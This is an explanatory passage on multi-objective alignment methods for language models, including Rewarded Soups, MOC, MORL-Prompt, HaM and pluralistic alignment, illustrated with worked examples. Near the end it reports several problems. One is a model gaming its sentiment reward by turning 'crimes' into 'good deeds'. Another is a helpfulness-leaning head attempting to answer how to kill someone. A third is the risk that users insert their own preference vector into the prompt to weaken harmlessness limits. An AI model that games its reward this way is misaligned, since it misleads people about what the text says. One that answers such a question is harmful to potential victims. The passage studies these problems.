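Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train just one model for each reward. Every model starts as a copy of the same pre-trained model. When a user chooses the weights $w_j$, the method averages the models' parameters:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_j w_j\,\theta_j$$

where $\theta_j$ stands for the parameters of the model tuned on reward $j$. Suppose a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful model and 0.6 in the harmless one. With a weight of 0.75 on helpfulness, it becomes 0.3. The developer trains two models once, and the user can then change the weights as often as they like.

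Averaging the two models' weights produces a new policy that may behave like neither model, whereas tossing a coin between them gives a response from one or the other. The averaged policy could be a good compromise, but nobody has trained it for that particular trade-off. *Rewarded soups* describes its solutions as Pareto optimal, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

### Putting the preference in the prompt

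Like the weight-conditioned networks for robots, a single language model can take the preference as an input. In Rewards-in-Context, a 2024 method by Yang, Pan and colleagues, the developer adds each training response's scores to its prompt, and the model learns which responses go with which scores. The user's weights then determine the target scores in the prompt. With two objectives, a weight of at least 0.5 sets the target to the highest score, and a lower weight sets it proportionally lower. Weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness set the helpfulness target to the highest score and the harmlessness target to 60% of the way up its range. Equal weights set both targets to the highest score, although achieving both may be impossible.

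He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, use reinforcement learning instead. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), puts a preference vector such as (0.3, 0.7) at the start of the prompt. Training has two aims. One is to increase the weighted sum of the rewards. The other is to keep the average reward vector close to the preference vector, by reducing the penalty

$$\max\big(\text{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}],\, \mathbf{p}) - \phi,\; 0\big)$$

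where $\mathbf{R}$ is the reward vector, $\mathbf{p}$ is the preference vector, MSE is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the preferences, and $\phi$ is the permitted error. The algorithm keeps adjusting the balance between the two aims to find updates that help both.

The preferences are therefore targets for the scores as well as weights. For a preference of (0.5, 0.5), average rewards of (0.5, 0.5) have a mean squared error of zero, while (0.9, 0.9) has an error of 0.16, even though both rewards are higher. The first aim instead favours higher rewards. He et al. argue that a higher reward is not always better, because the goal is to give users what they asked for. This makes more sense for humour, which a user may want only a little of, than for harmlessness.

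The MOC experiments used Llama models, two pairs of rewards, and eleven preference vectors. Training only a small number of added parameters made it possible to tune a seven-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

| Method | Models trained | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1 | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 6.69 | 9.26 |
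| Separate weighted sums | 5 | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 6.10 | 8.91 |

MOC more than doubled the hypervolume for humour and helpfulness but improved it by only about 10% for harmlessness and helpfulness. The comparison slightly favours MOC because it covered eleven preferences, while the separate weighted sums covered five. MOC's advantage is mainly in its scores, because simpler methods also gave users reliable control. Whenever a user asked for more of one quality, MOC and the separate weighted sums delivered more of it relative to the other, and Rewarded Soups nearly always did. MOC also worked for preferences that fell between the eleven used in training.

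Other researchers are trying to avoid retraining altogether. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* proposes a lightweight addition that adapts an existing model to different trade-offs.

### Hypervolume as the reward for a set of texts

*MORL-Prompt* (Jafari, Mekala and colleagues, 2024) uses hypervolume to train a small network that writes five-token prompts for another language model (a token is a word or part of a word). That model, whose parameters stay fixed, generates 128 texts from the prompt and an input sentence. Each text's three scores define a point in three dimensions, and the reward is the hypervolume of all the points, measured from zero.

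In one task, GPT-2 had to rewrite modern English in Shakespeare's style while keeping the content and making the sentiment positive. Jafari and colleagues compared hypervolume with three alternatives, using three random seeds for each. The first rewards the average of the style, content and sentiment scores. The second multiplies each text's three scores and averages the products. The third, multiple gradient descent, looks for an update that improves every objective at once.

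| Training method | Content | Style | Sentiment | Average score | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 19.6 | 79.3 | 38.3 | 45.7 | 30.9 |
| Hypervolume | 25.4 | 67.9 | 38.8 | 44.0 | 32.4 |
| Product | 34.6 | 57.8 | 35.1 | 42.5 | 36.0 |
| Multiple gradient descent | 22.4 | 66.5 | 38.1 | 42.3 | 31.2 |

Training on the average produced strong style but lost much of the content. Training on the product gave the best balance, with hypervolume in between. On the second task, translating German into English, the average product was 66.0 for the product method, 65.5 for the average and 63.2 for hypervolume. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the two volume-based methods work best, but their figures support this much more strongly for the product than for hypervolume. The comparison also favours the product method, because they chose the version of each model with the highest average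 product.

Hypervolume can be higher for a set of unbalanced texts than for a set of balanced ones. Suppose two rewards range from 0 to 1, and a prompt produces two texts that score (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9). Their hypervolume is 0.18 + 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.32. Two texts that each score (0.55, 0.55) have a hypervolume of only 0.3025, although the total score is the same. Multiplying each text's two rewards and averaging the products ranks the sets the other way, at 0.18 and 0.3025. A user who receives one text from the first set would always get an unbalanced one.

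Jafari and colleagues point out that a single outlier can also determine the hypervolume. If one text out of 128 scores (0.9, 0.9) and the rest score (0.1, 0.1), the hypervolume is 0.81, the same as if all 128 scored (0.9, 0.9). The average product of the two scores is about 0.016, which better reflects what a user would usually receive.

Variety is useful if something else will choose among the texts later. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a model to write several answers to each prompt. It draws random sets of weights, finds the best answer's score under each set, and averages those scores. Like hypervolume, this average is higher for the lopsided pair (0.725) than for the balanced pair (0.55). Adding a text worth (0.55, 0.55) to the lopsided pair wouldn't raise the average, because weighted sums never select that text, just as they never select policy B.

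### Hypervolume for summaries, policies and checkpoints

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, avoid the problem of lopsided sets by calculating a separate hypervolume for each summary. Qwen2.5-7B writes eight summaries of a document. A program called UniEval scores them on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and another score discourages unusual lengths. For each quality, the researchers set a reference point just below the group's worst score. To calculate a summary's reward, they multiply together its gains over these reference points. They compared this method with adding up the scores. Both versions use GRPO, a standard algorithm that judges each response relative to the others for the same prompt.

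On news articles, the four UniEval scores averaged 0.943 for the model trained with hypervolume, 0.922 for the model trained with the sum, and 0.921 for GPT-4. On US bills, the averages were 0.928, 0.912 and 0.904. Training with hypervolume also gave more even scores across the four qualities. On news, hypervolume rose by 68%, but this again exaggerates the improvement, since the average score rose by only about 2%. The comparison with GPT-4 is not a fair one, because UniEval supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, and GPT-4 was not trained on those rewards.

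Because the reference point moves, the ranking of two summaries can also depend on how bad a third one is. Suppose there are two qualities and the reference point is 0.1 below the worst score on each. Three summaries score (0.9, 0.5), (0.65, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.6). The first gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the second gets 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, so the second ranks higher. If the third summary scored (0.5, 0) instead, the first would get 0.30 and the second 0.20, so the first would rank higher.

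Mukherjee and colleagues apply hypervolume to several policies at once, which is closer to learning a Pareto set. Their method, HaM, trains one language model with five output layers, or heads, each acting as a separate policy. The heads share the rest of the network, so the model takes little more space than an ordinary one. A head does well on an objective if it gives high probability to responses in a fixed dataset that score well on that objective. Training adjusts all the heads together to increase the hypervolume of these results, without requiring anyone to state a preference in advance. A head that duplicates another adds nothing to the hypervolume.

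The exact calculation covers every combination of heads, of which there are 31 for five heads and over a million for twenty. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest a random approximation for larger numbers of heads but didn't need it.

They compared HaM with Rewards-in-Context and with separate weighted sums, using OPT models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. For harmlessness and humour, HaM's front dominated both alternatives in all three tests. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it dominated both in one test and only the weighted sums in another. In the third, no method dominated. However, each point on these fronts is one policy's result on one cluster of prompts, so a wide front may partly reflect differences between the prompts.

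In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues measure the hypervolume of checkpoints, which are versions of one model from different stages of training. They start with a weighted sum of accuracy, brevity and clarity on maths problems. After each training step, they test the model and multiply the next step's rewards by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$$

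where $\Delta HV$ is the hypervolume that the latest checkpoint adds. The multiplier is 0.5 if it adds nothing and approaches 2 if it adds a lot. The weights stay the same, so hypervolume affects how strongly the model learns but not which trade-off it aims for.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with three learning algorithms and three sets of weights. In four of the nine comparisons, the hypervolume method did better on all three objectives. In the clearest case, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0%, the average response shrank from 701 to 619 tokens, and clarity rose slightly. This was with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by the same number should therefore have no effect, so the improvement may come from chance or from other terms in the reward. The method saved little training time, reaching its front 2.5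 steps sooner with GRPO and about 1.5 steps later with each of the other two algorithms, out of about 64 steps.

The second method, which doesn't use hypervolume, did better. It gives more weight to objectives that the model still has room to improve and whose training also helps the others, and it needed about six fewer steps on average. The weight on brevity fell to about 0.2 because the model quickly learned to be brief. This is sensible for maths, but the importance of a moral value doesn't depend on how easily a model learns it.

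Lu and colleagues also tried PAMA, a method from *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) that greatly reduces the computation needed to combine objectives. The model trained with it solved only about 36% of the maths problems, but they had to write their own version because the code wasn't public, so the result may not reflect how well PAMA itself works. Their own methods helped much less with two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers were consistently less accurate. The methods worked best when the objectives could improve together and there was least need for a trade-off.

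The choice of reference point still affects results like these. *APEX* (2026), a method for models that handle both images and text, measures progress from a point early in training so that large initial gains don't inflate the score.

### The case for pluralistic alignment

Ordinary training from human feedback tends to produce a model that suits an average person. Pluralistic alignment aims for AI systems that reflect many people's values. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues argue that methods with several rewards suit this aim in three ways:

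- Each value can have its own objective.
- The system can switch between policies to suit different users. For example, an agent by Harland and colleagues watches how a person reacts to its actions. If the person seems displeased, it apologises, updates its model of their preferences and switches policy.
- The system can take account of everyone it affects, by giving each person a separate utility function and then combining the results.

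For the last step, they suggest a rule that favours people who are worse off. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight:

$$w_1 u_{(1)} + w_2 u_{(2)} + \dots + w_n u_{(n)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n$$

Suppose one person judges the home-energy policies only by comfort and another only by sustainability. If the worse-off person's score gets a weight of 0.7 and the better-off person's gets 0.3, B scores 2 while A and C score 1.9. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, A and C score 2.2 while B still scores 2. Both people's preferences are the same in each case, so the result depends on how much priority someone has decided to give the worse-off person.

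Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a single utility function for a whole population may reflect the average and neglect minorities. People could vote on a policy instead, but voting takes time and has known problems. Another difficulty is that one standard theory of human values lists ten, which is more objectives than most methods can handle efficiently. Vamplew and colleagues consider Rewarded Soups promising for larger numbers of objectives because it needs only one model per objective. That could work for ten values, but not for a million users who each have a separate objective.

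There is also too little data. Vamplew and colleagues point to PRISM, a dataset in which an unusually varied group of people rated responses on qualities such as factuality and safety and stated how much each quality mattered to them. Even PRISM is entirely in English and comes from online workers. When they wrote their paper, Vamplew and colleagues knew of no agent that combined all three forms of pluralism.

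### What the scores leave out

A reward model is an imperfect substitute for the people whose choices it learned from. He et al. acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence than the reward-model scores they report. Training can also produce text that scores well because of the reward model's mistakes. In an example from Jafari et al., the language model replaced "crimes" with "good deeds", which improved the sentiment score but reversed the meaning. The content score fell, so a second objective can help expose the problem, but only if it measures what the first one misses.

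Helpfulness and harmlessness scores also capture moral conflict only coarsely. In the tax example, a third answer could explain legal deductions and do well on both, so the first two answers conflict because the model failed to find a better one. A harder case is a user who asks for a neighbour's history of violence because they fear for their safety. Answering might protect the user but violate the neighbour's privacy, and a single harmlessness score would hide this conflict.

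Giving users a control also raises the question of who may set it. Few people would object if a user chose more humour, but other choices can harm third parties. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked their model about the most effective way to kill a person, the head that leaned towards helpfulness tried to answer, while the one that leaned towards harmlessness avoided the question. Both heads belong to the set of trade-offs the method is designed to find, so a user could pick either one, and the potential victim would have no say in the choice.

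A provider could set a minimum for harmlessness and let users choose any trade-off that meets it. The minimum would have to apply to each response, not to the average. With MOC, the provider would also have to stop users from writing their own preference vector into the prompt. Anyone who has the separate models used in Rewarded Soups can mix them however they like.

Ramé and colleagues hope their approach will limit "the cultural hegemony of a few individuals". It lets users choose the weights, but developers still decide which rewards exist and whose judgements the reward models learn from. A user who thinks the harmlessness model misunderstands their culture can lower its weight, but that also weakens its protection against real harms.
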